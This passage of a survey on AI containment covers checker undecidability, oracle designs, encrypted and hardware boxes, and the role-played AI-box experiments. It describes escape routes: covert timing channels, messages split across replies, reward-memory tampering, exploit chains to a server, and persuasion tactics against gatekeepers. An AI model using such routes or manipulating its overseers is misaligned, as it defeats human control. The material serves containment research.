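A harm-checker can make a mistake by approving a harmful program or by rejecting a harmless one. The theorem implies that any checker that always gives an answer will sometimes make a mistake, but its designers can ensure that its only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs.

Suppose programs in a simple language can do arithmetic, repeat steps, print text and open a dangerous valve with the instruction OPEN. They cannot create new instructions while they run. A cautious checker approves a program only if it does not contain OPEN.

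| Program | Checker's decision | Is the program harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Print 2 + 2 | Approve | No |
| OPEN | Reject | Yes |
| If 1 = 2, OPEN | Reject | No |
| Find an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, then OPEN | Reject | Nobody knows |

The checker always finishes, since it only has to read the program once. It never approves a harmful program, because nothing except OPEN can move the valve. But it rejects the third program, which is harmless because 1 never equals 2.

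The designers could add a rule that approves OPEN when it depends on a plainly false condition. The checker would then accept the third program and still be safe. But they could keep adding such rules forever without reaching a perfect checker. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on its own code and opens the valve only if the checker approves it. A safe checker can never approve this program, so the valve stays shut. The checker has therefore rejected a harmless program. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

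Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, uses a much more elaborate checker of this kind. It lets users add small programs to its core, and a component called the eBPF verifier first checks them for errors such as misuse of memory. The verifier accepts a program only if every path it explores is safe. It is cautious and sometimes rejects safe programs. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, describe a case in which it rejected valid networking programs after a restart and cut off a whole cluster of machines. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 code changes that programmers made because the verifier had rejected safe programs. In 27 of these changes, programmers had to split a large program into smaller ones.

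The verifier can also make the more dangerous mistake, because it is a complicated program with its own bugs. Sun and Su report in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that such bugs keep appearing despite extensive testing. The guarantee in the valve example likewise holds only if the checker and the machine work as their designers believe.

Most programs are much easier to judge than the ones in these proofs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones with 24 instructions, while running it for 128 steps missed none at any length. However, an AI trying to get past a checker will not write programs at random. The hardest programs in the proofs contain a copy of the checker, so keeping the checker's code secret would make such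 an attack harder.

### Blocking an action instead of predicting it

A gatekeeper can sometimes block a harmful action when a program attempts it, without having to predict what the program will do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles refunds and must stay within a limit. No procedure can predict for every possible agent whether it will keep to the limit, but a payment system that rejects every refund above $50 will enforce a $50 limit on all of them.

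In the worst case, predicting what a program will do is no faster than running it. If programs may run for only a fixed time, a checker can always find out what they will do by running them in a sandbox for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take about that long on some programs. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In a simulation with eight checkers, only the one that used the whole time was right about the program written to defeat it.

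Blocking also makes the theorem less applicable to the classic AI box. The theorem assumes that the AI has a harmful instruction available, and removing actuators is meant to take such instructions away. If an AI cannot send any signal to the valve, no program it simulates can open it.

This works only if the gatekeeper can recognise the harmful action. A payment system can easily compare a refund with $50, but no simple rule can pick out a misleading sentence or a drug design with a hidden flaw. In a text-only box, some sentences may have the same effect as HarmHumans, and the box cannot block them without blocking all text.

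### Proofs about particular systems

The main published objection to drawing practical conclusions from the theorem came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers need to understand only the program they have written, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, anyone can read a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and see that it will do nothing else.

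Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, which is why they assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any program. If it will run whatever program it receives, predicting what it will do is as hard as predicting what every program will do. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also follow any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons. This is a good reply, but it is weaker now than it was in 2021, because developers sell coding agents for their ability to write and run new programs. Those developers have to rely more on sandboxes and blocked actions. CSER also accepts that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice.

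An example in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* now supports the objection. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols before it stops as any program of its size can. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and the paper notes that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. Larger programs may need entirely new ideas, but the proof shows that some cases can be solved even though the general problem is impossible.

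Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that always stop. A neural network that does a fixed amount of computation has a limited number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice there are too many, because an input of only 40 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^320 possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that checks each answer and replaces a bad one with a harmless one. Such a system is safe by construction if someone can define "bad" precisely enough for a program to check, which is the main difficulty. They also warn that a guarantee about single answers may not hold when an agent runs the model in a loop, unless the number of steps is firmly limited.

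Proofs about large systems are possible but take a lot of work. The proofs for seL4 run to more than a million lines, and He, Li and colleagues use language models to automate part of such work in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. A proof also covers only what its mathematical model describes. The proofs of seL4's confidentiality are correct but do not cover timing, so a program could still leak information through the cache. Results proved about specific boxed agents also depend on how well the mathematics describes the real box.

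### Wider claims of impossibility

Yampolskiy goes further than the theorem and argues that the whole problem of controlling advanced AI is "not solvable". He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He argues that computer scientists normally establish that a problem has a solution before investing in it, and that nobody has established this for AI control. In his view, people can at best hope for "Safer AI" that is never completely safe.

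He is right to ask for evidence that control is possible, but the lack of such evidence does not prove that control is impossible. He says he wants to show impossibility in the mathematical sense, meaning that it follows from stated assumptions, rather than in the everyday sense that nobody can see a way. That would require an exact definition of "safely in control", and his definition leaves that phrase undefined. His conclusion is also limited because he focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. A solution for that case would probably work for easier ones, but we could infer little about the easier cases from a proof that the hardest one is impossible to solve.

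In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to the proposal of Melo and colleagues because a checker that covers one finite machine does not cover all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it rewrites itself. He adds that supervision by a second AI cannot solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need a supervisor too.

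He accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. That is mostly what developers need, since they run particular machines rather than every finite machine, and they can refuse to run a modified version until they have checked it. Checking every version would be slow, and impossible for an AI that rewrites itself every minute, so his result is a strong argument against allowing an AI to do that. His argument about supervisors applies only when the supervisor has to understand everything the AI does, and a $50 refund limit can be enforced without that understanding. He describes boxing as a sacrifice of generality, speed or certainty, and engineers already make such sacrifices when they use a cautious checker or a time limit.

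## Designs for boxed question-answering systems

Several researchers have designed boxed systems in far more detail than the early literature, which described locked houses and bunkers. Each design gives up something useful, such as long answers or fast computation, and each rests on assumptions that could be false. Engineers have built prototypes of some designs, but not of the ones with the strongest theoretical guarantees.

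### A short list of answers

The simplest design lets an oracle reply only with an item from a fixed list. Armstrong's oracle, which answers only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", can send at most about 1.585 bits per reply. Over 1,000 replies, that comes to 1,585 bits, or about 200 characters. An oracle would find it hard to persuade anyone with the equivalent of two ordinary sentences spread over 1,000 replies.

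This calculation assumes that the list is the only channel. If the oracle can also choose when to reply, and an observer can tell 1,000 different delays apart, each delay carries about 10 more bits. Operators can close that channel by releasing every reply at a fixed time.

A few bits can still steer an important decision, because the number of bits needed depends on how many options there are, not on what is at stake. Suppose a company has a million candidate drugs and keeps asking the oracle which half of the remaining list contains the best one. After 20 replies, the oracle will have chosen a single drug, and it could choose a slow poison if the list contains one.

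In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is superintelligent and that at least one possible message would get it released. The operators therefore limit its answers to a list that leaves out every such message, so the design is only as safe as the worst item on the list. In one example, the list consists of companies, and the oracle is asked whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is (N − r)/(N − 1), where N is the number of companies and r is the final rank of the one it named. With five companies, naming the best earns 1, the third best 0.5 and the worst 0.

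For questions without an obvious list of possible answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They don't explain how to estimate that length, which would presumably vary with the reader.

Several harmless messages can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask each of two oracles for half the answer. If they cannot check the first half until they have the second, both oracles could gain by supplying halves of a message that frees them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want operators to check, reward and shut down one oracle before they start the next. A single oracle must likewise maximize only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over many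 replies. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting the oracle after each run, which prevents some of these longer plans.

A system that can only choose from a fixed list of answers is the easiest design to build, and simple versions are common. An email filter, for example, chooses between two answers for each message, "spam" or "not spam".

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

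An oracle can also make its own answer come true. If it predicts that a share price will rise and investors trust it, they will buy the shares and push up the price. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to choose answers for their effect on readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" removes that reason. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, an event they call an erasure. An automatic process waits to see what happens in the world, scores the hidden answer and pays the reward. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read its answer. The rule is

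R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value and S is a score for accuracy. I equals 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there was not.

The scoring rule must give the oracle its best expected score for an honest answer. The rule −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error, does this. Suppose an oracle judges that a share is equally likely to cost $90 or $110 in three months. If it answers $100, it will be wrong by $10 either way and score −100. If it answers $90, it will score 0 or −400, an average of −200. Its best answer is therefore the average of the prices it expects. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when no one reads its answer.

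The answers describe what would happen if nobody saw them, which can differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

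A forecast that leaves out its own effects is useful as a warning. Someone who asks how many people will die in next winter's flu epidemic wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the forecast, and hopes to prove it wrong. The same property makes the answer less accurate for an investor. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists the effect of predictions on their own outcomes among the basic problems with oracles.

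The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if operators hide one answer in a hundred, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. An automatic process must also be able to measure the outcome. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators must test the treatment whenever an erasure happens, without having seen the answer. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

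*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imaginary world the oracle uses for planning, so people need not lose any real answers. Both versions assume that the system pursues the reward its designers wrote down, and both would fail if the oracle could tamper with the automatic scoring.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a physical box with a short time horizon. Their system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining rewards are zero.

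BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then all the rewards are final, so BoMAI has no reason to seek power over the outside world, even if it understands exactly how to get it.

However, BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might wrongly conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs about the reward fit BoMAI's experience equally well.

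Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising complicated world-models, which are programs that predict what BoMAI will observe. BoMAI considers a huge number of them. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A dangerous model has to track the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

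Their main safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the rewards of an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI caused during that episode. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that:

- the true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers;
- any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one;
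- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The result holds only in the limit because BoMAI starts out ignorant. The theorem does not give how many episodes BoMAI needs to become safe, and for any particular β there may be some chance that it never does. Cohen and colleagues give only an informal argument that the early period should be safe. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible, but the most dangerous system would be one that learned about the world unusually fast.

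The assumption about memory also needs more support. Cohen and colleagues compared ten standard test problems and found that successful programs tended to use bigger neural networks for bigger problems. Yet for two walking tasks of the same size, one network was four times as wide as the other, so network size also depends on a task's difficulty. They presented the comparison only as a sign that the assumption could be tested.

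Cohen and colleagues also designed the room, a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers. The operator sits in the glass box and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either gap rises, the system erases the computer's memory and explodes. They considered whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, but a typical person stops only one every few years. They thought a large company could afford the building.

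Nobody can run BoMAI, which its designers call "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Even a working version would have an incentive to give convincing answers, which would be correct only if the operator could tell right answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer and try again. This is too optimistic for questions such as how to design a dam, where acting on a persuasive but faulty answer can cause a disaster even though BoMAI had no incentive to cause one.

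### Running the AI on encrypted data

Designers could box an AI by encrypting its computation instead of sealing the room around it. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets someone without the secret key process encrypted data and get an encrypted result.

A toy version shows how this is possible. A shopkeeper adds a secret number, 5,381, to each day's takings, so that $120 and $80 become 5,501 and 5,461. A bookkeeper adds these to get 10,962 without learning either amount. The shopkeeper then subtracts the secret number twice to get the real total, $200. This code handles only addition and is easy to break, whereas FHE is designed to be secure and allows any computation.

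In 2010 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed using FHE as a box. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The operators encrypt the AI and its data, and keep the secret key away from the machine.
2. The machine runs the encrypted AI, which produces an encrypted answer.
3. A checking program, also running under encryption, tests the answer.
4. The operators decrypt one bit, which shows whether the answer passed. They decrypt the answer itself only if it did.

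Christiano wanted to ask a dangerous AI to write a safe one and have a checker certify the result. The design also closes the covert channels that are a problem for other boxes. The machine performs the same operations whatever the encrypted data contain, so no one can learn what the AI is computing from the machine's timing or heat without breaking the encryption.

The box fails if someone breaks the encryption or steals the key, but its weakest part is the checker. No existing program can certify that an AI is safe, and no checker can be right about every program. The design is more promising for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. But if many answers pass the check, the AI can still influence people by choosing among them.

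Running an AI under FHE would also be extremely slow. *FHE can't save us*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that FHE increases the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and gives the example of taking nine seconds to multiply two numbers. That example is too pessimistic for language models, because newer systems pack many numbers into each encrypted block. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) took less than 100 seconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with Llama-3-8B, which performs billions of multiplications per token. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a system that processes a 128-token input in about six minutes on one graphics processor, while an earlier system took more than 27 minutes.

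Most such systems send each new token back to the user, who holds the key, before they can compute the next. In a box, this would release the AI's words one at a time, before any check. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process encrypted, which is closer to what Christiano's design needs. Their system took 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, so a 200-token answer would take about 30 hours. These projects aim to hide users' prompts from the companies that run the models and do not include an encrypted safety check.

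*FHE can't save us* also objects that whoever held the key would have a dangerous amount of power, because they would decide whether to release a superintelligence. This objection would remain even if the system needed little computation. Several countries could each hold part of the key, but the essay estimates that sharing the computation among them as well would require at least another hundred times as much of it. Plans to build such a box have been modest so far. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes the project of one person who started learning the necessary mathematics and programming in September 2023.

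### Limiting what the AI knows

Operators can also restrict the information that goes into the box. They can place the AI in a simulated world, as Chalmers recommended for early systems. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests running it in a virtual machine inside other virtual machines, so that an AI that broke out of one would still be inside another. According to the paper, this is useful mainly for a system that answers technical questions.

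Keeping oracles ignorant is more useful when operators compare several of them. Operators can put the same question to different systems that cannot communicate, and a lie will succeed only if every system tells the same one. The less the oracles know about one another, the harder it is for them to guess which lie the others will tell. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) extends the idea to several isolated superintelligences that check one another's work through an interface that people can audit. Both proposals depend on the systems being truly different, because copies of one model, or models that learned from much the same text, could give the same wrong answer without communicating.

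A more practical method is to remove a subject from a language model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for material related to biological weapons. The filter first selects documents that contain suspicious terms from a list, and a small language model then examines those more closely. This second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on text filtered this way, still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it.

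Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from training data, using medicine as a harmless test topic. For their largest models, the filter reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because many safeguards weaken as models improve.

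These experiments aimed to stop people from misusing models, but a developer could filter out other subjects, such as how to break into computers. The model could still get the missing information if it can search the web or if a user pastes it in. A very capable model might also work out some of it from what remains. Filtering out a few subjects would not keep a model from learning how people think.

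### What a container has to do

Any of these designs needs a secure machine to run on. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, illustrate the difficulty of securing one with the example of an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers and tries only to get a high score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number it can hold. An AI might do the same, then find a bug in the program that runs the game, and end up in control of the server without ever having aimed to escape.

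They set out six requirements for a container:

- It allows no input or output that the developers did not intend.
- The AI cannot alter the logs or the information that developers use to inspect it.
- Automatic checks shut the AI down if it misbehaves, and the AI can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
- Developers can repeat any run exactly, so that they can investigate odd behaviour.
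- Developers can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- Experiments on the same hardware cannot communicate with one another.

An air gap helps meet only the first of these requirements. Babcock and colleagues found that no software available in 2016 met all six, but thought developers could meet them by combining existing tools with a few new ones. They also divided containment into light, medium and heavy, according to how much it hinders the developers. Limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment, because it makes the AI much less useful and harder to study. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were enough for the research of the time, but probably not for an AI that could improve itself.

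Developers test an AI to find out whether it is dangerous, but they have to choose how strong to make the container before they know the result.

### Hardware made for confinement

Since 2025, computer scientists have proposed building some of these protections into the hardware. The most drastic proposal is *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a design for a hypervisor, the program that controls what a virtual machine can use. Ordinary hypervisors share a processor with the programs they control, which lets information leak through the cache. Guillotine would run on separate processor cores with their own memory, and the AI's cores would have no physical connection to that memory. The hypervisor could pause the AI, inspect everything in its memory and prevent it from creating new program code. The AI could reach a network or any other device only through the hypervisor.

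Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The AI works normally under supervision |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts or records more of its inputs and outputs |
| Severed | The AI loses all inputs and outputs but stays on for inspection |
| Offline | Switches cut the power and disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that people must replace them |
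| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines |

Seven administrators control the level of restriction. Any three can tighten it, but loosening it takes five, so an AI would have to persuade most of them. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

Mickens and colleagues published a design, not a working machine. It would need new processors, and the AI would have to go through the hypervisor even to use the graphics processors that do most of its computation, which would slow it by an unknown amount. The design also relies on a separate program to recognise misbehaviour, but doesn't specify how that program would work. It is unusual, however, in confining the serving system and not just a sandbox.

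Other projects use hardware already on sale. Some recent processors can run a "confidential" virtual machine, whose memory even the host computer's operating system cannot access. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 industry survey in which 18% of organisations already used such technology and 57% were trying it out.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, used Intel and Nvidia hardware of this kind to build a test environment for regulators. Before an agent starts a task, KNOX lists the actions the task should require. A monitor blocks all other actions and keeps a signed record, which regulators can verify without seeing the model's weights. The signed record added less than 1% to the running time. KNOX mainly protects against outsiders who plant malicious instructions in what an agent reads, and it assumes that the models come from a trusted source. It also uses a language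 model to judge whether an action complies with the law, and the model can make mistakes.

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the agent is hostile and has already taken over its own virtual machine. They put the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Every file or network request must go through the supervisor, which checks it against the user's rules, records it and adds any password it needs. The agent never sees the passwords and cannot alter the records.

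Abdollahi and colleagues built a working prototype and measured its speed on a small development board that approximates the intended hardware. File operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but the agent's transfer rate for large amounts of data fell by 51 to 70%. They expect this drop to matter little for typical tasks. Airlock still depends on the processor, its built-in software and the supervisor being free of serious flaws, and it does not close every covert channel. It also cannot detect the purpose of a permitted action, so an agent with permission to send email can still send fraudulent email.

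## Role-played AI-box experiments

Most of these designs still let people release the AI or relax its restrictions. In Guillotine, five of seven administrators have to agree, but in the classic box a single gatekeeper decides. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing how hard it would be to persuade such a gatekeeper to let the AI out. He played the AI himself because no advanced AI existed.

In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) describes his intended opponent as someone who was sure they could always say no, even to an AI that thought faster and better than any human. The two players, one acting as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resolve beforehand, as firmly as they like, to refuse to let the AI out. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper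 a small sum. Nathan Russell, who stood to gain $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who stood to gain $20 that July, both let Yudkowsky out.

### The rules

The players in those two games had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules after the second game. He said he had followed the AI player's half of them in both games anyway, and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's half earlier.

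The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything, but only within the story, so real bribes and threats are not allowed. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing "You are out" in reply to another question does not count, and neither does giving them something a real AI could use to escape, such as the blueprint for a molecular factory. Within these limits, the AI player may lie and manipulate freely.

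The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may be illogical, refuse without giving a reason or drop out of character. The gatekeeper may not make demands that the players cannot act out. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of any test, so the gatekeeper cannot declare that the cure killed the patients. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends or a committee.

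Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in a reply on the mailing list, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that he did not want people to read the transcript and decide that they would not have been convinced. He thought that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

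### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky describes the later games in his essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* After the first two games, people began to offer him thousands of dollars, for example $5,000, if he could convince them to let him out. He thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could do it, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it and played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, for a total of three releases in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

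The direction of the bets also changed. A gatekeeper who gave in during 2002 missed out on $10 or $20, while a later one had to pay thousands. Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones, but five games are too few to show that gatekeepers hold firm once they have real money at risk. If the stakes made no difference, both of his losses would still fall among the three high-stakes games three times in ten. A little more evidence comes from the one gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game, who wrote afterwards that he had deliberately tried not to care about the money and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win.

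A large bet does not necessarily make the game more realistic. In the story, a gatekeeper who comes to believe that the AI is friendly has good reason to release it. But a player with $5,000 at risk has a reason to refuse, regardless of what they believe about the story. A real gatekeeper would have much more to lose, but also much more to gain if the AI really could cure diseases.

### Doubts about the secret transcripts

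Secrecy makes it hard to rule out more mundane explanations for the wins. Garret, a reader who admired Yudkowsky's writing, objected that keeping experimental data secret is "anathema to science". He thought it far more probable that the AI player had paid the gatekeeper to report a release, perhaps $500 up front and $500 afterwards. Another theory was that Yudkowsky had persuaded the gatekeepers that a reported escape would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. The rules do not clearly forbid that argument, and the gatekeeper has the final say in disputes over their meaning.

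Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone or otherwise violating the spirit of the experiment, and says he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". One of his opponents, apparently Russell Wallace, wrote that both players had followed the rules in letter and spirit. But this opponent had kept the AI in the box, so he could vouch only for a game that Yudkowsky lost.

Garret later played the AI himself and lost. While preparing, he had thought of an approach that he believed could work only if nobody heard about it beforehand, which gave him some sympathy for the secrecy.

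Players could have a game checked without publishing it by letting a trusted outsider read the chat and answer a few questions about it, such as whether anyone offered a bribe. The programmer Hal Finney suggested a public interview before the game to show how committed the gatekeeper was. Neither would catch a deal the players made privately elsewhere, but both would make a win more convincing.

### Later players

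The best-known later player uses the name Tuxedage. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. Later that year, he reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won once as gatekeeper and once as the AI. His opponent in the game he won as the AI, SoundLogic, had won every previous game as gatekeeper. Someone else read the chat and confirmed that it followed the rules. Tuxedage then lost two more games as the AI and won two, finishing the year with three wins and three losses in that role.

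He had tightened the rules for the gatekeeper, who could no longer answer every message with "k" or browse the web during the game. He wrote a script in advance and kept up a fast pace so that his opponent had little time to think. He did not believe that any one argument works on everyone, and advised AI players to find whatever would move their particular opponent, mostly by emotional means. Even so, he thought that gatekeepers should win by default. As far as he knew in 2013, he and Yudkowsky were the only AI players who had won, out of a great many games, though he later added one more.

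SoundLogic's later comments are more informative than the result. After a fair amount of thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out, and described having gone through a fairly long phase of wanting to do so. With a real AI, that change of mind would have come too late, which suggests that a compulsory delay between the decision and the release could be a simple and useful safeguard. The standard rules remove this safeguard by allowing the AI player to skip any waiting period.

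In a more recent account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer called datawitch describes a game against a housemate, Ra, who played the AI. They sat in separate rooms and played for about four hours with no money at stake. Before the game, datawitch thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, and afterwards felt as if they had "run a social marathon". Ra knew datawitch well, an advantage that AI players usually lack against strangers, but datawitch pointed out that an AI could learn as much from years of private chat logs.

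Several readers were unimpressed, and two offered to play as gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, betting at least $10,000 against $1,000. An AI player would break even on that bet by winning one game in eleven. Another reader reported easily winning as gatekeeper against a friend in about 2015.

AI players who lost have published accounts too. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper behaved like a slow bureaucracy for two hours and twenty minutes, outlawing some proposals and referring others to colleagues. The AI player still obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones and permission to release tiny robots into the atmosphere. The AI player lost under the rules because the gatekeeper never agreed to open the box, but a real AI with those concessions would hardly have needed that agreement. One commenter on the game claimed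 never to have lost as gatekeeper, and attributed this to simply playing to win.

In *AI Box Experiment*, another player announced a plan that they expected to work on most gatekeepers, including themselves. *Gatekeeper Victory*, the account of the game, shows that the plan exploited the gatekeeper's duty to keep replying. The AI player presented a program that would supposedly keep sending deliberately disgusting text until the gatekeeper typed the words to release the AI. The gatekeeper did not type them, and a real gatekeeper could also have looked away from the screen.

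Reported results probably include too many escapes, because a gatekeeper who wins as expected has little to report. But winning gatekeepers seem more willing to release the transcript, so the available transcripts include too few escapes. In *AI Box Log*, an early published example, the AI stayed in the box. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) is an exception, a long account of winning as the AI. The top comment on it confirmed Yudkowsky's prediction about publishing, because the reader said they would never have done what this gatekeeper did.

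### Whom the game favours

The AI player has an advantage because the gatekeeper has to read and answer for hours, decides alone and cannot get independent evidence about the AI's claims. A sensible laboratory would instead let staff end a conversation, require several signatures for a release and independently test any cure the AI offered. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who could physically release the AI but had no right to, and left it to others to try them. Low stakes also help the AI player, because giving in has almost no real consequences and makes a better story than refusing for two hours.

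Other features help the gatekeeper, who knows that nothing will happen if they refuse, that the promised cures do not exist and that the session will soon be over. A real gatekeeper might face the same AI every working day for years. The ban on tricks is an even bigger advantage. Vinge's prisoner gets out by giving helpful advice, and Armstrong's oracle by supplying designs with hidden flaws, but neither method would win this game. The game tests only open persuasion, which may not be the easiest way out of a box.

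The AI player's largest handicap is being human. If an ordinary person can sometimes talk their way out of the box, a much better persuader should succeed more often under the same conditions. This inference is sound, and it no longer requires imagining a superintelligence, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports randomised trials in which existing AI systems beat skilled human persuaders. But it applies only to boxes with the same conditions, and a real box need not give one isolated person sole authority to release the AI.

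Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they are too limited to show how often gatekeepers would release an AI. Even if his five games were a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and the players were volunteers from a small community that already took the subject seriously. But he set out to test his opponents' claim that no words could persuade them to release the AI, and one honest counterexample is enough to refute that. If the reports of Yudkowsky, SoundLogic and datawitch are accurate, several people who were certain they would refuse did not, so a gatekeeper's own confidence deserves little weight. Someone who suspects side deals can discount the 2002 games, but to dismiss the other reports they would have to suspect several unconnected players as well.

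### Language models as prisoner and guard

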